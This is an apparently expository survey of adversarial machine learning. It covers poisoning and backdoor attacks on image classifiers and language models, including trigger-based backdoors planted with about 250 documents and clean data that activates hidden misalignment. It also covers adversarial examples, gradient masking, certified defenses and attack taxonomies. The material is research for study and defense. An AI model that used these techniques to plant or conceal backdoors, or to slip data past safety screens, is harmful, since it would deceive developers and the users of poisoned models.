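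Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, did far more damage with a single example by designing it carefully. Designing it means solving two problems, one inside the other:

- **Outer problem:** choose the planted example that maximizes the trained model's loss on a separate set of examples.
- **Inner problem:** train the model on the original data and the planted example, minimizing the training loss as usual.

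To judge a planted example, the attacker has to work out what model would result from training on it. Retraining on every possible image would be infeasible. Biggio and colleagues avoided this by using a property of support vector machines, which is that only some training examples determine where the boundary goes. As long as these examples stay the same, a small change to the planted example shifts the boundary smoothly, and the attacker can calculate by how much. The attack starts with a mislabeled copy of a genuine example, moves it a small step in the direction that most increases the loss, updates the model, and repeats until the loss stops rising.

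They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, one planted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. A 7 labeled "1" gradually became straighter at the bottom and looked more like a 1. The planted image was about 1% of the training data, and Kearns and Li's limit would have allowed an ideal algorithm to keep the error near 1%.

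The attacker in this experiment knew the algorithm and all the training data, and results varied a lot between runs because the datasets were small. The method also requires a great deal of computation for large neural networks, because each step involves training a huge number of parameters. Cinà and colleagues reviewed a decade of attempts to reduce that computation and still considered it unclear whether anyone could seriously lower a deep network's overall accuracy under practical conditions.

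### Backdoors

An attacker who ruins a model's accuracy risks discovery, because the developer will probably test the model before using it. A backdoor avoids this risk because the model misbehaves only on inputs that contain the attacker's trigger.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays someone else to train a neural network. A dishonest trainer copies some of the training images, stamps a small mark on each copy, and gives the copies a false label. The network then learns to classify ordinary images correctly and to give the false label when the mark is present. The customer's test images don't contain the mark, so the network passes the tests.

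In an experiment with handwritten digits, the attacker used one bright pixel in a corner as a trigger to make the network read any marked digit as the next one up. This worked more than 99% of the time. The network's error rate on unmarked digits was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of a network trained on clean data. The attack also worked when marked images made up only 10% of the training data.

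The researchers also trained a network to recognize US traffic signs, with triggers about the size of a Post-it note. The attack was meant to make it read marked stop signs as speed limits:

| Trigger | Average accuracy on ordinary signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
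| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The bomb trigger was less well hidden than the average accuracy suggests, because the network's accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. The yellow square also worked outside the dataset. Gu and colleagues photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network identified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

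They then retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on clean images of Swedish signs, as a customer might after downloading it. This weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it. The new network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on marked ones, while a network retrained from an original without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. Strengthening the neurons that responded to the trigger made the backdoor more effective, but also reduced accuracy on ordinary signs.

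The attacker in these experiments controlled the whole training process, and sometimes changed its settings to make the attack work. Later attackers needed only to contribute data, and they found triggers that were harder to notice than a sticker. Cinà and colleagues describe some that spread a faint pattern over the whole image, and others that look natural, such as sunglasses that make a face recognition system misidentify the wearer.

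### Poisoned data with correct labels

In a clean-label attack, every label is correct, so a radiologist checking the labels in the training data would not detect the attack, though they would spot a scan of a healthy lung labeled "pneumonia".

Suppose an attacker wants the hospital's classifier to call one particular patient healthy, although the patient's scan shows pneumonia. The attacker takes a scan of a healthy person and changes its pixels very slightly to reduce

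mismatch = ‖features of the altered healthy scan − features of the patient's scan‖²

The features are the numbers that a network calculates in its inner layers before it chooses a diagnosis. The altered scan still looks healthy to a radiologist and is labeled healthy, but its features are almost the same as those of the patient's scan. When the hospital trains the final layer to classify the altered scan as healthy, the network is likely to classify the patient's scan as healthy too, even though the attacker never alters that scan.

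This is a targeted attack, which changes the model's answer for chosen inputs and needs no trigger. According to Cinà and colleagues, the method works when the hospital keeps a pretrained network's inner layers fixed and the attacker knows them. If the hospital retrains those layers, the two scans may no longer have similar features. Attackers have partly overcome this by designing the altered image against several networks at once. Later methods also work when the developer trains the whole network from scratch, but Cinà and colleagues thought that how well these methods perform without inside knowledge needed more study.

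Attackers have also used correctly labeled images to lower a network's overall accuracy, but they had to alter a large share of the training set. An attacker who can only add a few images to a public collection can't do that.

### Poisoning text from the web

Language-model developers collect much of their text from websites that strangers can edit. A malicious change to a Wikipedia page, for example, only has to survive until a developer copies the page. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which Carlini and others argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public pretraining dataset.

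Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. One earlier experiment used 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, far more than most people could slip onto the web unnoticed.

Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest received over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared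 and then produce gibberish.

They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant that the text had noticeably deteriorated. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Carlini's team thought an attacker could poison a share of Dolma about 1,700 times the share poisoned for the largest model.

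The researchers also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still mattered much more than their share of the training data. One likely reason is that the trigger never appears in the clean text, so training on another billion ordinary documents does little to change how the model responds to it.

Two further experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5% worked about equally well once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference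 to how many poisoned examples were needed. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service.

The results don't show that 250 web pages could plant a dangerous backdoor in a current commercial model. Producing gibberish is harmless and probably easy to learn, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it without training the model further. A backdoor that makes an AI agent sabotage a certain kind of task might need many more examples. The researchers also assumed that the poisoned documents reached the training set, but a filter for low-quality text might well remove pages of random tokens.

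Souly and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive on whether such a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. When they continued training the Pythia model on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Other researchers had found that gibberish backdoors survived training as an assistant, but in models trained on less text than is usual for their size.

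The number of poisoned examples isn't a useful measure for every kind of training. Rando and Tramèr poisoned the human ratings that developers use to teach a model which answers people prefer. They had to poison about 5% of the ratings to create a backdoor that worked on any request.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data made little difference. In *Homeopathic Learning*, however, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data made a backdoor appear when the poisoned data alone had not created one.

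Clarke and colleagues instructed a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The answers contained only numbers, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another model's behaviors from such data if both started from the same model. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. The resulting model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

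Longer training doesn't explain the change, because a model trained on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps never answered in German. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German at most 4.0% of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of them were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned lists could link the German habit to either the task of continuing lists or the name Michael. Training favors the task because it is more prominent. The habit then doesn't show on ordinary questions, since they don't involve number lists. The clean lists involve the same task without the habit, so they rule out the task and leave only the name.

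They describe this with a simple regression model:

share of the habit learned = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*꜀ the number of clean ones. The value *q* runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, for clean data on the same task. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the name. The researchers illustrate the formula with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, which gives:

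| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Similarity *q* | Share learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 6% |

The last two rows match other results in the paper. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions removed the effect, and Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists before it learned anything, however many clean ones there were. But the formula doesn't explain why another model, Gemma 3, learned the habit from 50,000 poisoned lists alone.

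The effect also occurs outside number lists and without one model imitating another. In an experiment with old-fashioned bird names, adding 20,000 examples with modern names raised the share of 19th-century-style answers from at most 10% to 71.9%, again only for Michael.

Another experiment used training examples in which a prompt asked an assistant to cheat on how its work was scored, and the assistant did so. Developers use such prompts in training so that the model will link the cheating to the request and behave well without it. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before this training. When 80% of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7% under that prompt but was 4.5% under a normal one, so a developer who tested only normal prompts would have missed the change.

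A small image classifier showed a weaker version of the effect. Clarke and colleagues marked digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch and labeled them "7". The patch worked on those digits with or without clean copies of them in the training data. Adding the clean copies made the backdoor spread to digits the researchers had never poisoned, and raised the share of marked 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s that the classifier read as 7 from 9.8% to 60.5%.

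In all the language-model experiments, researchers fine-tuned small models on data they had designed, so it isn't known whether the effect occurs in pretraining or in much larger models. Even so, the effect undermines the natural safety check of training a test model on a suspicious batch of data. A developer who saw nothing wrong with the test model and then mixed the batch into a larger dataset could create the backdoor the test was meant to catch.

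### Defenses

Filtering removes suspicious examples before training. It works best against crude poison, such as mislabeled scans or visible stickers, and worst against data that looks harmless. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) separates filters that read the data as text from detectors that also use the model's response to it. It reports, in line with earlier work, that content filters miss some harmless-looking data that still causes harmful behavior. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed that an AI model could, given enough attempts, write training data that passed a safety screen and still made another model misaligned.

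Clarke and colleagues propose removing any feature that distinguishes one source of data from another, such as a template or a tag. When they removed the names from all the number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They have not yet tested this as a defense, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger would have to guess which features to remove.

Robust training limits the influence of poisoned data that gets through. For example, the network detector could use the median of its past data instead of the average. One planted measurement would then have almost no effect, however large it was, although an attacker who planted enough of them could still move the median.

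Differential privacy also limits the effect of planted records, but the limit weakens as the attacker adds more, because the factor of e^ε for one record becomes e^(*k*ε) for *k* records. Keeping that factor below 3 for 250 poisoned documents would require an ε of about 0.004, far stricter than the settings at which DP-SGD already loses a lot of accuracy.

A certified defense comes with a proof that an attacker who controls up to a certain number of training records can't change a given answer. One approach is to split the training data into separate groups, train a model on each, and let the models vote. Suppose a hospital trains 50 classifiers this way, and 40 diagnose pneumonia while 10 diagnose bronchitis. If a record's own contents decide which group it joins, each planted record can affect only one classifier. Fourteen planted records could narrow the vote to 26–24 at most, leaving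 the diagnosis unchanged, but fifteen could produce a tie.

The proof holds for any poison, including clean-label attacks and backdoors, but each classifier learns from only a fiftieth of the data. For a language model, withstanding 250 poisoned documents would require a lead of more than 500 votes, so the developer would have to train over 500 models, each on less than 0.2% of the text.

Other defenses target backdoors after training. Cinà and colleagues describe methods that inspect a model for signs of tampering, reconstruct the trigger, clean the model, or block inputs that seem to contain a trigger. These are the main options for a customer who never sees the training data. Further training on clean data can also help, but some of the backdoor may remain, as it did with the Swedish traffic signs.

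### How the surveys divide the field

Cinà and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers from 15 years, mostly about images. They divide poisoning into indiscriminate attacks, which lower a model's overall accuracy, targeted attacks on particular inputs, and backdoors. They also classify attacks by what the attacker knows and whether the victim trains a model from scratch, fine-tunes an existing one or pays someone else to train it. The training arrangement affects which attacks make sense. For example, a dishonest trainer would have little reason to use an indiscriminate attack, because the customer would reject an inaccurate model. The survey also matches about 45 attacks with more than 70 defenses based on their assumptions.

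Tian and colleagues' survey, also from 2022, covers attacks and countermeasures in both ordinary training and federated learning, which Cinà and colleagues mostly leave aside. More recent guides differ in how finely they divide the subject. NIST's 2025 taxonomy has separate entries for targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning and clean-label backdoors, among others. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, combines them all into one attack because it classifies attacks by technique rather than by the attacker's goal.

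Cinà and colleagues' three types still fit the newer attacks, but their measure of an attacker's strength doesn't. They grade attacks by the share of the training data the attacker controls, and the lowest grade covers shares up to 10%. Souly and colleagues' attack on the largest model used about one sixty-thousandth of that 10%. A developer who relied on such grades would conclude that poisoning gets harder as the dataset grows, but the attacker may still need only 250 documents and have more places to hide them.

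Kearns and Li's limit still holds because it concerns average error, which a backdoor hardly affects on ordinary inputs. A model can meet their guarantee and still produce the output an attacker chose whenever the trigger appears.

Whether a training example is harmful can depend on the rest of the dataset, since Clarke and colleagues' poisoned lists had no effect until the researchers added clean ones. The survey, however, defines data filtering as the removal of potentially harmful training points, which suggests that a developer can judge each point separately. Cinà and colleagues also knew of no poisoning attack on privacy. Researchers have since used poisoning to expose private training data, as a later section describes.

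## Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a trained model err. Security researchers call this kind of attack evasion, and it leaves the training data unchanged. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to see could fool image classifiers. Researchers at first attributed this to the complexity of neural networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that even a very simple model is vulnerable if its input has enough dimensions.

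### Many small changes add up

Suppose a hospital's classifier multiplies each of a scan's 1,000 pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. A positive score means pneumonia, and a negative one means healthy. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε can lower the score by darkening every pixel with a positive weight and brightening every pixel with a negative one. All these changes push the score the same way, so

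shift in score = ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

If every weight has size 0.1 and ε is 0.01, the shift is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1. A scan's score then drops from 0.5 (a 62% probability of pneumonia) to −0.5 (38%), and the classifier labels the patient healthy. No pixel has changed by more than 1% of the range from black to white. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.03.

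Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when ε was 0.25.

A neural network isn't linear, but they argued that most networks behave almost linearly over short distances because that makes them easier to train. The attacker can therefore use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each pixel became brighter. Their fast gradient sign method needs only one such calculation:

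altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

The sign is +1 for pixels the attacker should brighten and −1 for those to darken. On handwritten digits, again with ε at 0.25, the method raised a simple one-layer classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changes of this size are visible, but people can still read the digits.

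### Taking smaller steps

The gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step can miss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps of size α instead, recalculating the gradient each time:

next image = clip(current image + α × sign(gradient at the current image))

If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, clipping moves it back to that limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works the same way, and attackers often repeat it from several random starting points within the limit.

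The extra steps matter most when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared the methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The one-step method got a classifier to give a randomly chosen wrong label for 2% of images, and the iterative method for 99%. Carlini and Wagner's own attack searches for the smallest change that works, by minimizing

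size of the change + *c* × penalty for not yet getting the chosen label

where *c* sets the balance between the two. It succeeded every time. One version could produce any label by changing only the last bit of each pixel value, which nobody could see.

### Attacking through a substitute

These attacks need the model's parameters to calculate the gradient. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how an attacker who sees only labels can calculate it on a substitute model instead:

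1. The attacker collects a few typical inputs, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. The attacker asks the target model to label them and trains a substitute on the answers.
3. For each input, the attacker makes a copy, altered in the direction to which the substitute's output is most sensitive, and adds it to the collection.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 several times, the attacker creates adversarial examples for the substitute and sends them to the target.

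They tested this on a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained for them and ran on its own servers. The substitute was only 81% accurate, but 84% of the adversarial examples made for it also fooled MetaMind's model. When the researchers started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute was 67% accurate and 79% of its adversarial examples fooled MetaMind's model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports success rates of 96% against a model on Amazon's service and 89% against one on Google's, with 800 queries.

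Adversarial examples transfer in this way because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights, according to Goodfellow and colleagues. Unlike a competitor stealing the model, the attacker doesn't need an accurate copy of the target, only a substitute that responds similarly to changes in the input. The success rate still depends on the substitute's design, and ranged from 43% to 76% across the nine designs that Papernot and colleagues tried against another digit classifier.

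### Through a printer and a camera

An attacker outside a computer system can't set individual pixel values. To test adversarial images under this limit, Kurakin and colleagues printed images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to an ImageNet classifier. They used 102 randomly chosen images and the one-step attack, which changed pixel values by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The classifier correctly identified 79.8% of the photographed originals and 36.4% of the photographed adversarial images.

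Subtler changes often failed to survive the printer and camera. An iterative attack that aimed for the least likely class cut accuracy to 1.0% on the digital files but only to 60.0% on the photographs. The researchers had also made the attack easier by holding the camera straight in front of the page in normal indoor light. Later attacks accounted for the camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment using the model's predictions on photographs to calculate the changes, and accuracy fell to zero in many cases.

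### Defenses that hid the gradient

Defensive distillation at first seemed to stop these attacks almost completely. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reports that it cut one attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45%. To use it, the developer trains a network, then trains a second one of the same size on the probabilities the first one outputs. During training, the developer divides each class's score by a constant, such as 100, before converting it to a probability. The finished network skips this division.

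Carlini and Wagner found that defensive distillation had mainly disrupted the attacks' arithmetic. The defense divides the network's scores by 100 during training, so the network learns scores about 100 times larger. Suppose it gives pneumonia a score of 500 and healthy a score of 0. In training these become 5 and 0, which gives "healthy" a probability of 0.7%. Without the division after training, the probability is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient rounds to zero too, so the attacker can't tell how to change the image. Dividing the scores by 100 again was enough to make one older attack work. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the scores directly, succeeded on every image and needed changes hardly larger than for an undefended network.

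This problem is called gradient masking. The model is still vulnerable, but its gradient no longer helps an attacker find the weakness. Attacks through a substitute model avoid the problem because the substitute has its own usable gradient.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, then examined nine defenses from a single leading conference, all of which were supposed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven depended on gradients that an attacker couldn't use directly, and the researchers found ways around each type:

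| Why the gradient is unusable | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| The defense cleans up the image with a step that has no useful gradient | Runs the step as usual, but calculates the gradient as if it left the image unchanged |
| The defense makes random changes to the image or network | Averages the gradient over many random changes |
| A long chain of calculations makes the gradient vanish or explode | Rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the chain |

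Six of the seven defenses fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy under attacks that stayed within the limits set by the defenses' designers, and the seventh kept 55%. These figures are for each method alone, although some designers had combined theirs with adversarial training.

Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs of gradient masking. One is that black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks, even though a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Another is that the model resists attacks with no limit on how much they can change the image, since such an attack could replace the whole image.

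### Adversarial training

One of the two defenses that didn't rely on unusable gradients kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who trained networks on adversarial examples with the correct labels. The aim is to choose parameters that minimize

average over the training images of (highest loss that any allowed change can cause)

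In adversarial training, the developer attacks the current model at each step to find harmful changes to the training images, then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network this way using their one-step attack and cut its error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later used projected gradient descent (PGD), a much stronger attack, and reported accuracy under attack of 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10.

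Adversarial training with PGD protects a model only if PGD finds changes close to the worst possible. Mądry and colleagues had no proof of this, but when they started PGD from 100,000 random points around an image, the final losses were all similar. They conjectured that other attacks using the gradient would do little better. Adversarial training also takes far more computation than ordinary training, needs larger networks, and gives only limited protection against kinds of change the model wasn't trained on. It can also affect privacy, as a later section explains.

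*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports recent figures from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, where the attacker may change each color value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the most robust model is 93.6% accurate on unaltered images and 75.28% accurate under attack. The best ordinary model is 99.5% accurate on unaltered images.

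Part of that accuracy gap comes from differences in design. The leaderboard's 98 robust CIFAR-10 models average 12.0 percentage points below the best ordinary model, but 7.6 points below ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Models that classify larger photographs remain harder to protect. On ImageNet, 30 robust models average 46.7% accuracy under attack, although the attacker may change each pixel value by only half as much as on CIFAR-10.

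### Certified smoothing

A leaderboard can test only known attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the most common class has probability *p*₁ and the runner-up *p*₂, the answer can't change within

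radius = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a position on a bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of a scan as pneumonia and 10% as healthy. The radius is then 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

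The proof works because a small change to the scan moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues used an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which also underlies the likelihood ratio attack, to find the classifier whose answers would change most. Even for that classifier, pneumonia stays the most common answer until the change reaches the radius. The proof therefore covers any classifier, however large. On ImageNet, it gave these results:

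| Radius | Accuracy guaranteed within the radius | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. The developer also has to estimate the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

These figures can't be compared directly with the leaderboard's. Changing all 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 out of 255 gives a total change of 1.74, so a guarantee with a radius of 1.0 doesn't cover the leaderboard's attacks.

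Newer versions remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classifying each copy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) calls this approach the state of the art. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also trained the classifier with an adversarial objective, which raised guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.7 percentage points at a radius of 0.75 and by 3.8 at 1.00.

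### Why adversarial examples exist

The linear argument explains how small changes add up, but real networks fit it imperfectly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many of the flat pieces that make up a network's output. The network therefore isn't linear along that path, although its gradient can still point in a useful direction. The argument also doesn't explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit.

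Ilyas and other researchers proposed in 2019 that classifiers respond to patterns that predict the right answer but that people don't notice. For example, a faint texture might be more common in a hospital's scans of patients with pneumonia. Using the texture makes a classifier more accurate, but an attacker can add or remove it without visibly changing the scan.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) tested whether adversarial changes contain patterns that help classify images but that people don't notice. In one experiment, researchers altered photographs slightly so that a classifier gave them a wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered photographs with those wrong labels. To a person, the training set would have looked mislabeled. Yet the new network classified ordinary photographs much better than chance, so the changes must have contained real information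 about the classes. This helps explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since different networks can learn the same patterns. It also helps explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy, since it discourages the network from using those patterns. But the experiment doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way.

Shafahi and other researchers gave a different, geometric explanation. They showed that, for some distributions of data, any classifier that makes a few mistakes must have adversarial examples. Suppose each input consists of 1,000 independent numbers, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong. However those mistakes are arranged, at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of a misclassified input. That is close, since two random inputs are typically about 45 apart.

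Real photographs don't follow such a distribution, because neighboring pixels are related and most combinations of pixels don't resemble anything. People still recognize the altered images, which suggests a much more robust classifier is possible. The two explanations are compatible, because geometry can put mistakes close to most inputs while the patterns a network learns determine where those mistakes are.

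### Why language models are harder to test

Researchers testing an image classifier can agree on the largest allowed change to an image and count the wrong labels. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on language models are harder to define, defend against and evaluate. The title of the 2026 conference version claims that this research "Is Not Making Any Progress".

"Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often have another language model judge a model's answers. Some of these judges count anything except a refusal as harmful. If a defense uses a filter similar to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers as the judge. A model that refused every request would also look safe, so researchers have to measure whether a defended model is still useful across an open-ended range of tasks.

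Attacks on language models also have no equivalent of the limit of 8 out of 255 on pixel changes, because a safe model should withstand any text. Following the gradient works less well on tokens than on pixels, and Rando and colleagues report that people still found worse failures than automated methods did. A defense may therefore pass an automated test only because the test is weak, as defensive distillation did. Results on commercial models are also hard to reproduce, because companies often update the models without notice.

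Rando and colleagues consider several objections, including that researchers have finally moved from simplified problems to real ones and that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that the second may be true on average, but say that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved. They still see value in demonstrating real vulnerabilities, even when the harm is hard to measure. For scientific progress, they recommend narrower problems with formal definitions. Researchers can measure the improvement from 46% to 75% on CIFAR-10, for example, only because they kept using the same dataset and a similar limit on the attacker. The drawback is that those scores don't measure how a model would handle a sticker on a stop sign.

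## How the general surveys classify the attacks

To classify poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks in one survey, researchers have to decide which differences between them matter most. Many later surveys built on a scheme from Berkeley researchers who worked on spam filters and network intrusion detectors, which classify input as harmful or harmless.

### Eight ways to attack a spam filter

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, classified attacks by three properties. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, revised the definitions and used them to sort earlier research:

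- **Influence.** A causative attack changes the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for weaknesses in the finished classifier.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets harmful input accepted as harmless. An availability attack disrupts normal use, usually by getting harmless input blocked.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns a particular message or person. An indiscriminate attack succeeds if it works on any of a broad class.

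With two options for each property, there are eight classes. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words occur can't tell the two apart, so if it learns that the first message is harmless, it may let the advertisement through. In a causative availability attack, the spammer mixes ordinary words into obvious spam until the filter starts blocking normal mail. An exploratory integrity attack needs no training data, since the spammer just replaces suspicious words with synonyms.

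The fourth combination, exploratory availability, fits less well. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a spammer who puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a huge mailing, so that bounced messages and angry replies flood the victim's inbox. This attack doesn't depend on the filter having learned anything. They acknowledge that exploratory availability attacks on the learning component itself are uncommon, and suspect that attackers have easier ways to cause the same disruption.

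The scheme also describes a game in which the defender chooses a learning algorithm and the attacker chooses how to manipulate the data. Influence determines whether the attacker can act before training, and the other two properties determine which errors harm the defender most. A defender who expects a targeted attack should worry about a few very harmful errors, which would barely change the average error rate.

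*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes how the scheme led the Berkeley group to an attack that real spammers did not seem to be using. Known attacks on filters were mostly exploratory, so the group tried a causative availability attack on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam. The attacker sends emails containing an entire dictionary. Once the filter trains on them as spam, it scores every word in the dictionary as more likely to be spam and blocks so much legitimate mail that the user may switch it off. In the targeted version, the attacker tries to block one expected email, such as a competitor's offer, by guessing words it will contain and sending only those.

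The group defended the filter by training it with and without each new message and discarding any message that made it noticeably less accurate. This rejected every dictionary email. The filter correctly classified 95% of legitimate mail, down from 98%, and 87% of spam, up from 80%. But the defense measures each message's effect on accuracy separately, so it could miss a backdoor, or poison like Clarke and colleagues' that works only alongside clean data.

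### Adding privacy, knowledge and the choice of error

The original scheme had no category for stealing information, so Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third kind of security violation. They also foresaw that an attacker might poison training data to make a model reveal other people's records.

They also added a distinction between two limits on an attacker. A spammer can write any message but can send only so many, so the natural measure of the attack is the number of messages it needs. An attacker on a computer network can't add new hours to the traffic record, only increase the traffic in existing ones, so the natural measure is the size of the change. In one test, an attacker who could see only the traffic where it entered the network added enough to raise average volumes by 10%. A detector trained on the altered record then missed 28% of denial-of-service attacks, which flood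 a network with traffic, up from 3.67%. A poisoning rate of 1% is therefore not comparable to a 1% change to every data point.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) extended the scheme to classifiers with many classes. It classifies attacks by which inputs the attacker wants misclassified, and also by whether the attacker needs a specific wrong answer or would accept any. It also divides the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters.

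"Wild Patterns" questions whether a black-box attacker ever starts with no knowledge. If a malware detector runs each program and monitors its behavior, adding code that never runs can't change the result, so the attacker has to know what kind of evidence the detector uses. Someone attacking an image classifier already knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess from its purpose what sort of pictures it was trained on.

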